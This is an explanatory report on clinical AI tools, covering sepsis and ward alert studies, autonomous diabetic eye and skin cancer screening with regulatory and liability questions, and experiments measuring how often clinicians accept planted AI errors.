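Nurses in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* also complain of a barrage of false alarms, some of which treated a bowel movement as an emergency. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, recalls that his hospital's computer system flagged a new patient for sepsis. The hospital's protocol required him to give a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis, and too much fluid can be dangerous when the kidneys have failed. The supervising nurse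 told him to follow the protocol anyway, and the patient got a slow infusion only because a nearby doctor stepped in.

The alert may well have been right about the infection, but the protocol was dangerous because it tied one treatment to the alert and gave Hart too little authority to depart from it. He was formally part of the decision but could not stop the error himself. Nurses' unions have since demanded protection for members who disregard automated advice. One person's account cannot show how often this happens, but the low predictive values make the complaints about false alarms believable.

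COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, sent far fewer alerts. If a patient's data differ too much from its training data, the software labels the case "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, report an average of 1.65 alerts per nurse per month in two emergency departments. Nurses closed only about 6% of the alerts without responding. In more than half of their responses, they said they would notify a doctor immediately. The response rate stayed steady for five months, but that is a short time to judge whether alert fatigue will develop.

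### Fewer deaths, but no random assignment

The San Diego team compared 5,065 septic patients from before COMPOSER went live with 1,152 from the five months afterwards. After launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital. Using a statistical model that adjusted for the season and for how ill patients were, the team estimated that 11.4% would have died without the tool (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference of 1.9 percentage points amounts to about 22 fewer deaths among the 1,152 patients.

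Much of that difference depends on the model's prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The actual death rate before launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 percentage points. The prediction may be right, but no group of patients went without the tool during the same months to test it. Deaths fell significantly at one of the two hospitals and did not change significantly at the other.

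Earlier antibiotics could plausibly explain a real benefit, since patients received them sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor. But nurses probably made that promise most often when the patient obviously had sepsis, and those patients might have received prompt antibiotics anyway. The study also did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

A before-and-after comparison would be stronger if it also included wards that lacked the tool over the same period. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that the evaluation of CHARTwatch, a Canadian deterioration alert, compared 13,649 general-medicine admissions from before and after launch with 8,470 admissions to specialist units that never had the alerts. This allows for hospital-wide changes, though the two kinds of unit may still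 differ in other ways.

TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) came from Johns Hopkins University, where nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how it replaced a pop-up at one community hospital that appeared whenever a patient met a few fixed criteria. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on its use at five sites, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts clinicians acted on within three hours than among those whose alerts went unaddressed, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

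The study cannot establish the review's conclusion that acting on the alerts reduced deaths. TREWS was running for every patient, and which alerts got a prompt answer depended on clinicians rather than random assignment. Clinicians may answer quickly when sepsis is obvious and easy to treat, and hesitate when a patient has several serious illnesses. These patients are more likely to die however clinicians respond to the alert. This is confounding, in which a difference between the groups affects both how quickly clinicians respond and whether patients die.

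An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 alerts, half for clear cases and half for unclear ones. Of the patients, 8% die in the clear cases and 16% in the unclear ones, and answering an alert does not affect survival. Clinicians promptly answer 80% of the alerts for clear cases and 40% of those for unclear ones.

| | Answered promptly | Not answered promptly |
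|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 400 patients, 32 deaths | 100 patients, 8 deaths |
| Unclear cases | 200 patients, 32 deaths | 300 patients, 48 deaths |
| All | 600 patients, 64 deaths (10.7%) | 400 patients, 56 deaths (14.0%) |

In the example, answering alerts promptly appears to cut the death rate by 3.3 percentage points, the same as in the TREWS study, even though the alerts are useless. Researchers can adjust for differences in the record, such as age and blood results, but not for what the doctor saw at the bedside unless someone wrote it down. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians rush to the patients who look closest to death. TREWS may save many lives, but the comparison does not show how many.

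The same difficulty affects a one-year ward study from 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*. Its software flagged 2,906 of 35,627 admissions. The researchers assigned the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours to the AI-guided group and the rest to "usual care". Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the AI-guided group and 2.07% of the usual-care group. But unless the analysis took account of timing, a patient who had a cardiac arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would be counted as "usual care", which would make responding look protective even if it had no effect.

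Pooling studies does not remove such biases. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). The interval is narrow because of the amount of data, and it does not measure how well the studies separated the effect of the alerts from other changes.

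### CONCERN and the nurse's worry

Nurses often notice that a patient looks paler or seems slightly confused before the vital signs change. They check such patients more often and add comments to the record, but other staff rarely read those comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues built the CONCERN Early Warning System to make nurses' concerns visible. It looks for patterns in nurses' charting, including how often and when they assess a patient. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red risk level that the whole care team can see.

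Rossetti's team tested CONCERN in a year-long randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The trial covered 60,893 hospital encounters in 74 units of two health systems. The investigators randomised whole units, so that either all the staff in a unit had the scores or none did. If they had randomised patients, nurses who saw scores for some of their patients might have changed how they watched the others. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed deaths in hospital, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unexpected transfers to intensive care and readmissions as outcomes.

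In units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units. NEJM Journal Watch calculates that one death was avoided for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given moment was 36% lower (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), according to Peter Liu's summary for JournalFeed. This is much better evidence than that from the TREWS or COMPOSER studies, because units were randomly assigned to use the tool and the comparison included patients whose warnings staff ignored.

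However, the trial randomized only 74 units, even though it covered 60,893 encounters. Units differ in how ill their patients are, and with so few, random assignment may not balance the groups perfectly. Staff also knew whether they had the scores. A drop in deaths of more than a third is very large for a tool that only displays information, and a second trial in other hospitals would make the result easier to believe.

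Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* announced that CONCERN shortened the average stay by more than half a day, and the original analysis put the reduction at about 9%. In 2026 the investigators published a correction that lowered the figure to 4% (95% confidence interval 1% to 7%), as Yin and colleagues report. For a five-day stay, that is about five hours.

Patients in the CONCERN units were also about 25% more likely to go to intensive care. More transfers could mean that more patients deteriorated, or that staff moved patients while treatment could still help. The lower death rate favours the second explanation. The extra transfers also increase demand for intensive care beds, so a hospital with few to spare might not get the same benefit.

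CONCERN and the first Epic model both drew on what clinicians had already noticed, but the information reached different people. Epic's alert could warn a doctor about possible sepsis after the doctor had ordered antibiotics for it. CONCERN passes a nurse's concern to colleagues who may not share it yet. These include doctors who can order treatment or a transfer, which the person who first notices a problem often cannot do.

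Rossetti said the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs". A hospital that used CONCERN to justify having fewer nurses would therefore weaken the tool, because overstretched nurses have less time for the extra checks it relies on. The tool could also weaken if software began to write nurses' notes or record vital signs on a fixed schedule, because the charting pattern that reveals nurses' worry might fade. The hospital would have to validate the model again after such a change.

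### Other randomised trials

In September 2026, Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of ward surveillance, and the overall evidence is much less encouraging than CONCERN's results. Their main analysis of deaths combined six trials with 13,716 observations. For alerts based on predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 2.31. This interval is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a large harm. Alerts based on fixed rules and continuous monitoring with sensors gave similarly uncertain results, and the reviewers rated their confidence in all of these comparisons as very low. The main analysis excluded CONCERN because its units included intensive care.

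Two recent trials show how hard this research is. In CoMET, reported in 2026, only some beds had a display of the patient's risk. Staff evidently found the display useful, because they tended to move patients who seemed sicker into those beds, but this undid much of the randomisation. SCREEN, published in *JAMA* in 2025, tested electronic sepsis screening on wards. When the reviewers added it to their analysis, the odds of death with rule-based alerts were 0.86 times those under standard care (95% credible interval 0.53 to 1.41). This estimate is more precise than the earlier one but still inconclusive.

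Trials can more easily show that alerts speed up treatment than that they reduce deaths. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that in a Thai emergency department, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. Faster antibiotics ought to save some lives, but a trial would need to be far larger to detect the difference.

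*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for VITAL-MD, a larger ward trial planned in South Korea to test software that predicts cardiac arrest. In its stepped-wedge design, every group of patients starts with usual care and the groups switch to the new system at randomly chosen times. This lets the investigators compare care with and without the software regardless of who answered the alerts. At least one author is affiliated with the Seoul company VUNO, so independent replication will matter here too.

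## Screening where no clinician reads the image: diabetic eye disease and skin lesions

Unlike a ward alert, software that reads eye photographs for diabetic damage or sorts suspicious moles can decide some cases without a clinician checking the result. Regulators and health services accepted this partly because specialists are scarce and partly because both tasks are narrow enough for researchers to measure the error rate in advance. The evidence is considerably stronger for eye screening than for skin lesions.

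### From a photograph to a referral

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule. They tested IDx-DR, an AI system used to examine patients in the primary care clinic.

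A clinic staff member photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and once on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the four images are good enough. If they are not, the staff member tries up to three times. If the images are still not good enough, they widen the pupils with eye drops and try up to three more times. Another algorithm looks for the signs that eye doctors use, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single answer.

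The possible results are that the patient has more than mild retinopathy, that the patient does not, or that the images are too poor to tell. Patients with more than mild disease need to see an eye specialist, and the others should have another examination in a year. The result goes directly into the patient's electronic record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, and no specialist has to look at the images first.

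### The IDx-DR trial

Between January and July 2017, the investigators enrolled 900 adults at ten American primary care practices. All had diabetes with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial and is listed among the authors' affiliations. To guard against interference, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to it and the results until the data were final.

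The investigators tested the software against a much stricter standard than a second reading of the same pictures. Expert photographers photographed each patient's retinas again, in stereo and over more than twice the area. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin then graded the new images by majority vote, without knowing the software's result. The investigators had complete results for 819 patients.

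| | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software did not | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Operators obtained usable images from 96.1% of the patients whom the Wisconsin readers had graded.

The investigators had discussed targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity with the FDA beforehand. Specificity was comfortably above its target. The sensitivity result is less decisive because its 95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, includes values below 85%. The formal statistical test required the investigators to show only that sensitivity was above 75%.

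Judging by the photographs, only one of the 25 patients the software missed had sight-threatening disease, and it flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. When the investigators also used scans that measure retinal swelling to identify sight-threatening disease, they found that the software had missed 4 of the 51 patients who had it.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. One reason for the gap is that the laboratory experts had graded the same flat images that the software analysed, and some swelling does not show in flat images. A less demanding reference standard would have raised the software's measured sensitivity without benefiting patients.

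Of the 33 patients without usable images, 10 had more than mild retinopathy. A clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would miss those 10, so patients without usable images also need a specialist's examination.

The software also checks only for diabetic retinopathy. It gave a negative result to 6 of 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of 26 with changes that can occur with macular degeneration. Those results were correct for diabetic retinopathy, but a patient who is told the eye test was clear may not realise that it checked for only one disease.

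In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

### The manufacturer's liability

The manufacturer, not the clinician, takes on contractual liability for the system. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". The manufacturer probably accepts liability because clinics would hardly use the system otherwise. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that primary care doctors may not feel comfortable judging a retina themselves. A doctor liable for the software's mistakes would therefore be accepting a risk they couldn't reduce. Many would want a specialist to check the images, which would defeat the purpose of screening without one.

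The company is better placed to carry that risk because it controls the software, knows the error rate from the trial and can spread the cost of claims across all its customers. Liability also gives it a financial reason to keep the system accurate. Putting that liability in a contract applies Hanhart and Zohar's view that trust belongs with people who can answer for a tool. But compensation cannot restore a patient's sight, and the company's liability presumably does not cover a clinic that forgets to send the referral.

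### Examinations, referrals and follow-up

The best argument for the system is that it reaches people who would otherwise not be examined. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the randomised ACCESS trial, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed an eye examination to 100%. This is not very surprising, since staff can do the test on the spot, without a separate appointment.

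Patients who test positive need another appointment, and the benefit depends on whether they go. Suppose 1,000 people have retinopathy that needs attention. If half of them see a specialist who never misses it, 500 cases are found. If all 1,000 have their eyes photographed instead, software with 87% sensitivity flags 870. But if only half of those go to their referral appointments, specialists see 435, fewer than the 500 found without the software. A clinic that buys the camera therefore also needs someone to book appointments and contact patients who miss them.

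False referrals use up some of those appointments. In the trial, 65 of the 238 patients the software flagged (27%) did not have more than mild disease. The investigators had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, so false referrals may make up a larger share in an ordinary clinic. If 10% of patients had more than mild disease, about half of referrals would be false. An eye specialist examines everyone before treatment, so the harm is mostly a wasted visit, though that matters more where there are few specialists.

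Other companies have followed. EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, had a sensitivity of 95.7% for retinopathy needing referral in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes from the English national programme. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) covers three studies of a system called AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a test by IDx-DR's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, of a version that uses a cheaper handheld camera and one image per eye. Cheaper equipment could bring the test to more clinics, but these accuracy studies cannot show whether fewer people lose their sight.

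### DERM and the urgent skin cancer pathway

GPs in England referred more than 650,000 people to the urgent suspected skin cancer pathway in 2023/24, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. The NHS did not diagnose or rule out cancer within its 28-day standard for 120,000 of them. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so dermatologists spend much of their time on harmless lesions while people with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait.

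DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, is meant to remove some harmless lesions from the queue. After a GP's referral, trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for examining skin. DERM assigns the lesion to one of seven categories, ranging from melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer, to benign. If a lesion has features of several categories, DERM assigns it to the most serious one. An NHS dermatologist reviews the images of any lesion it labels as cancer or pre-cancer.

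Dermatologists assess lesions that are unsuitable for the software, including those on palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes and those obscured by hair. These unsuitable lesions made up about 25% of lesions in the company's NHS data.

The NHS can handle benign results in two ways. With a "second read", a dermatologist checks the images before the patient is discharged. Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) describes this as an option, using consultants the company contracts. In autonomous use, nobody checks the images, and the patient leaves the urgent pathway with the result and advice to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes.

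NHS England suggests that hospitals consider starting with a second read, then move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It does not specify the miss rate or number of cases that would justify that confidence. In October 2026, the South East region began introducing autonomous DERM at all 18 of its NHS trusts, which serve 9 million people (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). The company estimates from modelling that the trusts could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment and save 13,500 consultant hours a year.

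### NICE's conditional approval

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its advisory committee at first recommended more research on DERM, and NICE's consultation draft raised concerns about missed cancers or delayed diagnoses when DERM worked alone. Some of those involved asked for a formal review, and the review panel ruled that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. The committee had accepted that DERM would probably miss no more cancers than dermatologists and that hospitals could manage the risks. Under the framework, those findings supported using DERM while research continued.

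NICE's final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), therefore allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence. Hospitals must monitor its accuracy regularly, and a healthcare professional must review the result for anyone with black or brown skin. NICE can withdraw its approval if the company does not produce the evidence.

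NICE wanted to know how many lesions are eligible for DERM, how well it works on darker skin, and how accurate it is compared with teledermatology, in which dermatologists assess images remotely. It also asked whether DERM frees up dermatologists, since patients who leave the urgent queue may join the routine one.

In March 2026, NICE reclassified the comparison with teledermatology from essential evidence to evidence that would support a later decision. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* now finds "good indirect evidence" on that comparison, but still only limited evidence on darker skin and on the effect on services. NICE says the committee cannot make a positive recommendation at the end of the three years without the essential evidence.

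### How many cancers DERM misses

Skin Analytics (2026) says DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". The 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because about 94% of discharges would be correct even if the NHS discharged everybody.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 eligible patients, 600 have cancer. If DERM's sensitivity is 97%, as in the company data that NICE reviewed, and its specificity is 42%, as in an economic model that NICE considered, it would discharge 3,948 people without cancer and 18 with it. About one in 220 discharged patients would therefore have cancer.

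Dermatologists also miss cancers. NICE reviewed two studies that compared them with DERM. DERM-003 used face-to-face examinations, and DERM-005, published as *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, used teledermatology.

| | Sensitivity: DERM | Sensitivity: dermatologists | Specificity: DERM | Specificity: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 (face to face) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
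| DERM-005 (remote) | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |

The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap in both studies, so neither shows that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists. But neither study tested whether DERM and dermatologists are equivalent. The clearest difference is in DERM-003, where dermatologists who saw the patient in person cleared far more of the harmless lesions.

Skin Analytics also says that independent work has "proven" DERM to be at least as good as a face-to-face assessment. It cites *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a 2024 report by the consultancy Edge Health. When dermatologists ruled out melanoma face to face, they were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for DERM. This is encouraging but not proof, because Edge Health compared DERM's results with pooled data from published studies of dermatologists. The figures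 therefore come from different patients, and they cover only melanoma.

### What the second reader finds

NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone had a sensitivity of 95%, a second read would raise it to about 98%. Among the 600 cancers in the example, that would cut the number missed from 30 to 12.

Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM handled at their hospital department in North West England (*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*). Reviewers checked 519 of them, including 208 whose images were unsuitable for the software. Of the other 311, the reviewers discharged 231 and sent 80 for an appointment. Four of the 80 were cancers that DERM had judged benign: one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do.

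Four in 311 is about 1.3%, more than double the 0.5% implied by the company's figure, though with such small numbers the difference could be due to chance. The true rate could also be higher, because nobody biopsied the 231 lesions that the reviewers agreed were harmless. Skin Analytics charges £17 a case for a second read, so checking all 311 would cost about £5,300, or £1,300 for each cancer found. The 80 appointments are a larger burden, since 76 of them went to people without a missed cancer.

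Second readers overruled DERM even more often in an earlier study, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), which covered 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals. NICE notes that they overturned 40–50% of the discharges DERM proposed. Overturning so many discharges removes a large part of the saving in dermatologists' time, which is why hospitals want to drop the second read. The company also changed the algorithm partway through the study (Anderson, Lo and Guitera, 2024, in a commentary of the same title), and results for one version may not apply to the next.

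Earnshaw and colleagues found that DERM had classified one invasive melanoma as an actinic keratosis, a pre-cancerous patch. The patient still got an appointment, because this hospital saw everyone with that label. But in its 2022 letter, Skin Analytics wrote that hospitals "often but not always" treat actinic keratosis as high risk, so the patient might have waited much longer elsewhere. Among 318 lesions that went to biopsy without a prior review, DERM's exact diagnosis was right in 28.6% and the dermatologist's in 61.6%. The researchers worry that a wrong label could sway the dermatologist who sees it, and suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign".

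The largest recent results come from fully autonomous use. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) summarises a conference presentation on 8,391 patients at two hospital sites. The report does not name the software, but it describes a device in Class III, the highest risk class, and DERM's maker says DERM is the only skin cancer AI with that certification. The software discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other, between 2,100 and 2,600 people in total. At a miss rate of 0.5%, roughly 10 to 13 of them would have had cancer. The researchers described false negatives as "rare" and found no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up.

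They also estimated that the autonomous pathway would increase clinical capacity by 62% compared with face-to-face care. A good teledermatology service would be a harder comparison, because people working from images can also clear many cases. At these two sites, remote dermatologists discharged a further 24–25% of patients.

### Darker skin

Fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, so even a study of thousands of patients can provide almost no evidence about them. No participant in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of those in DERM-005 did. Of the 1,230 lesions Earnshaw and colleagues studied, 16 were from patients recorded as Asian and 4 from patients recorded as African.

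In more recent company data, DERM missed no cancers in people with the two darkest skin types on the standard six-point scale. This is reassuring only if the data included many cancers in this group. If there were only ten and DERM found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in four. NICE and NHS England therefore kept the second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years.

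Skin Analytics replied that the existing service fails these patients. It told NICE that a third of high-risk skin cancers are on non-urgent pathways, where people may wait up to 12 months, and that Black and Asian patients are more likely to be placed there. But DERM assesses only patients whom GPs refer urgently, so it would help the others mainly by freeing dermatologists to see them sooner. It is also unsuitable for lesions on the palms and soles, where a larger share of skin cancers occur in Black and Asian patients.

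### The dermatologists' objections

According to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*, the British Association of Dermatologists said after NICE's decision that "all patients should have some input from a dermatologist" until there is more evidence. The association does not oppose the technology. Rubeta Matin, who chairs its AI working party, said that diagnostic AI "has huge promise" and that safe triage would significantly ease the pressure on services.

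Clinical experts told NICE that a dermatologist who sees a patient in person can examine the whole body and find a cancer that nobody had asked about, though they acknowledged that dermatologists currently have too little time to do this. Rare cancers are another concern because, according to NICE's *Safety considerations*, developers had not tested such tools on every type. A dermatologist can also diagnose and treat a harmless but painful condition on the spot, whereas DERM can only move the patient to another waiting list.

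Skin Analytics' main reply is that waiting is dangerous too. Its *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) cites NHS figures showing that 17,454 urgent patients in one quarter, 11% of the total, waited more than four weeks for a first assessment. If DERM shortened those waits, it could prevent harm even while missing a few cancers. But this argument needs evidence that DERM shortens waits, which is one of the things NICE still wants the company to show.

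Patients are divided. In the conference study, 86% consented to an autonomous decision, but NICE's lay members preferred a face-to-face assessment and were concerned about AI that worked without a professional's review. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports a study of more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, and participants preferred tools that clinicians use in a GP surgery to ones that patients use alone at home.

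### Why skin is the harder case

The two systems have the same basic design, but they differ in what happens to the patients they clear.

| | Eye photographs | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there more than mild retinopathy? | Could this lesion be cancer or pre-cancer? |
| Reference standard | Expert grading of new images of every patient | Biopsy, mostly of lesions that looked suspicious |
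| Positive result | Eye specialist | NHS dermatologist |
| Unusable image | Retakes, eye drops, then a specialist | Dermatologist |
| Negative result | New examination in a year | Advice to watch the lesion |

This design depends on controlled conditions, including trained photographers and the right equipment. International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* describes a study in which researchers gave ten consumer apps photographs of 193 lesions. None reached both of the researchers' accuracy targets, and one missed all 20 melanomas. DERM is a regulated product with far better evidence, but its maker, Skin Analytics, is also relaxing the conditions. In June 2026, it announced DERM Zero, which assesses lesions in places such as pharmacies from an ordinary smartphone photograph, without a dermoscope. Hospital results with dermoscopes are weak evidence of how well DERM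 Zero will work.

Eye screening checks for disease in people without symptoms, many of whom would otherwise not be examined. A system that misses 13% of cases may still find more disease than the existing service. DERM's patients, by contrast, have a lesion that already worried a GP. Without the software, a dermatologist would have assessed them, so autonomous use removes a safeguard.

A patient whose diabetic eye disease is missed should have another test within a year, but a patient wrongly discharged after a skin lesion check has no routine follow-up appointment and may never see a dermatologist. Advice to watch for changes helps, but someone who has just been told that a mole is harmless may be slower to worry about it.

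Finally, these mistakes are hard to count. In the IDx-DR trial, experts also graded images of the patients the software cleared, but nobody biopsies a mole that the software classifies as benign. A missed cancer is therefore found only if the patient returns, much as missed breast cancers in MASAI appeared between screenings. Earnshaw and colleagues could identify their four missed cancers only because dermatologists were still checking, and a hospital that stops this second read loses that information.

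The NHS could check whether discharged patients are later diagnosed with cancer, or have dermatologists re-read a random sample of their images. Suppose a hospital discharges 2,000 people a year through DERM and re-reads the images of 10% of them. If 0.5% of discharged patients have a missed cancer, the sample would contain about one, which is far too few to judge whether the software is getting worse. If 18 such hospitals pooled their samples, they would expect about 18 missed cancers and would probably notice if the rate doubled.

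## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

When a hospital has a clinician oversee an AI, it assumes the clinician will accept the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Routine care rarely shows whether this happens, because nobody has marked which answers were wrong. Researchers therefore plant errors in the AI's advice and count how often clinicians accept them.

### Radiologists given wrong ratings

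In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was a new product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

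| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer, because some neighbouring categories lead to the same care.

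The table compares good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how these radiologists would have done without advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

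Nine readers are too few to show that AI errors don't mislead experts, and they did mislead the experts in Dratsch's study. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, because an expert can inspect the spot where the AI put a false mark on a scan but has nothing specific to check when the AI gives a wrong overall rating.

Clinicians may catch AI errors more or less often in practice than in these experiments. No patient was at risk, which may have made the readers less careful. But nearly a third of the later suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong, which gave readers far more chances to become suspicious than a good commercial product would. In real screening, the MASAI radiologists often overruled the software's highest-risk flags.

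Some older evidence comes from automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that the machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting, which put some patients at risk. The clinicians still caught a much larger share of errors than the radiologists did.

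### Doctors advised by a language model

An LLM gives the doctor an argument in fluent prose rather than a rating or a mark on an image. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Both groups could use their normal reference sources and had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

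Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next tests. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians had access to a model that outscored them, yet gained almost nothing from using it, possibly because they asked it worse questions. The researchers had carefully developed the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, whereas 29 of the 50 physicians had used an LLM less than once a month or never. The scoring may also have favoured the model because it rewarded complete written lists, which an LLM can produce in seconds but a doctor short of time may not. Still, there was probably some under-reliance, with physicians rejecting or ignoring good advice.

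Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the opposite mistake, following incorrect AI advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group was given error-free recommendations, while the other was given recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

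| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the three altered cases was about 28 points, twice the reported difference.

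However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT. Good advice may partly explain why physicians in the error-free group scored well, and the other group lost that help in three cases. The results therefore show that errors in the advice lower performance, but not that these physicians would have done better with no advice. The researchers attribute the whole gap between the groups to automation bias, which this comparison cannot establish.

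*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested PreA, a chatbot that prepared information for specialists before visits, in real clinics and found no sign that doctors copied it. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not, and it did little better than guessing. They call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's assessments. But a doctor who accepts a correct assessment may write the same notes as one who reaches it alone, and the researchers did not plant errors to test whether doctors would catch them.

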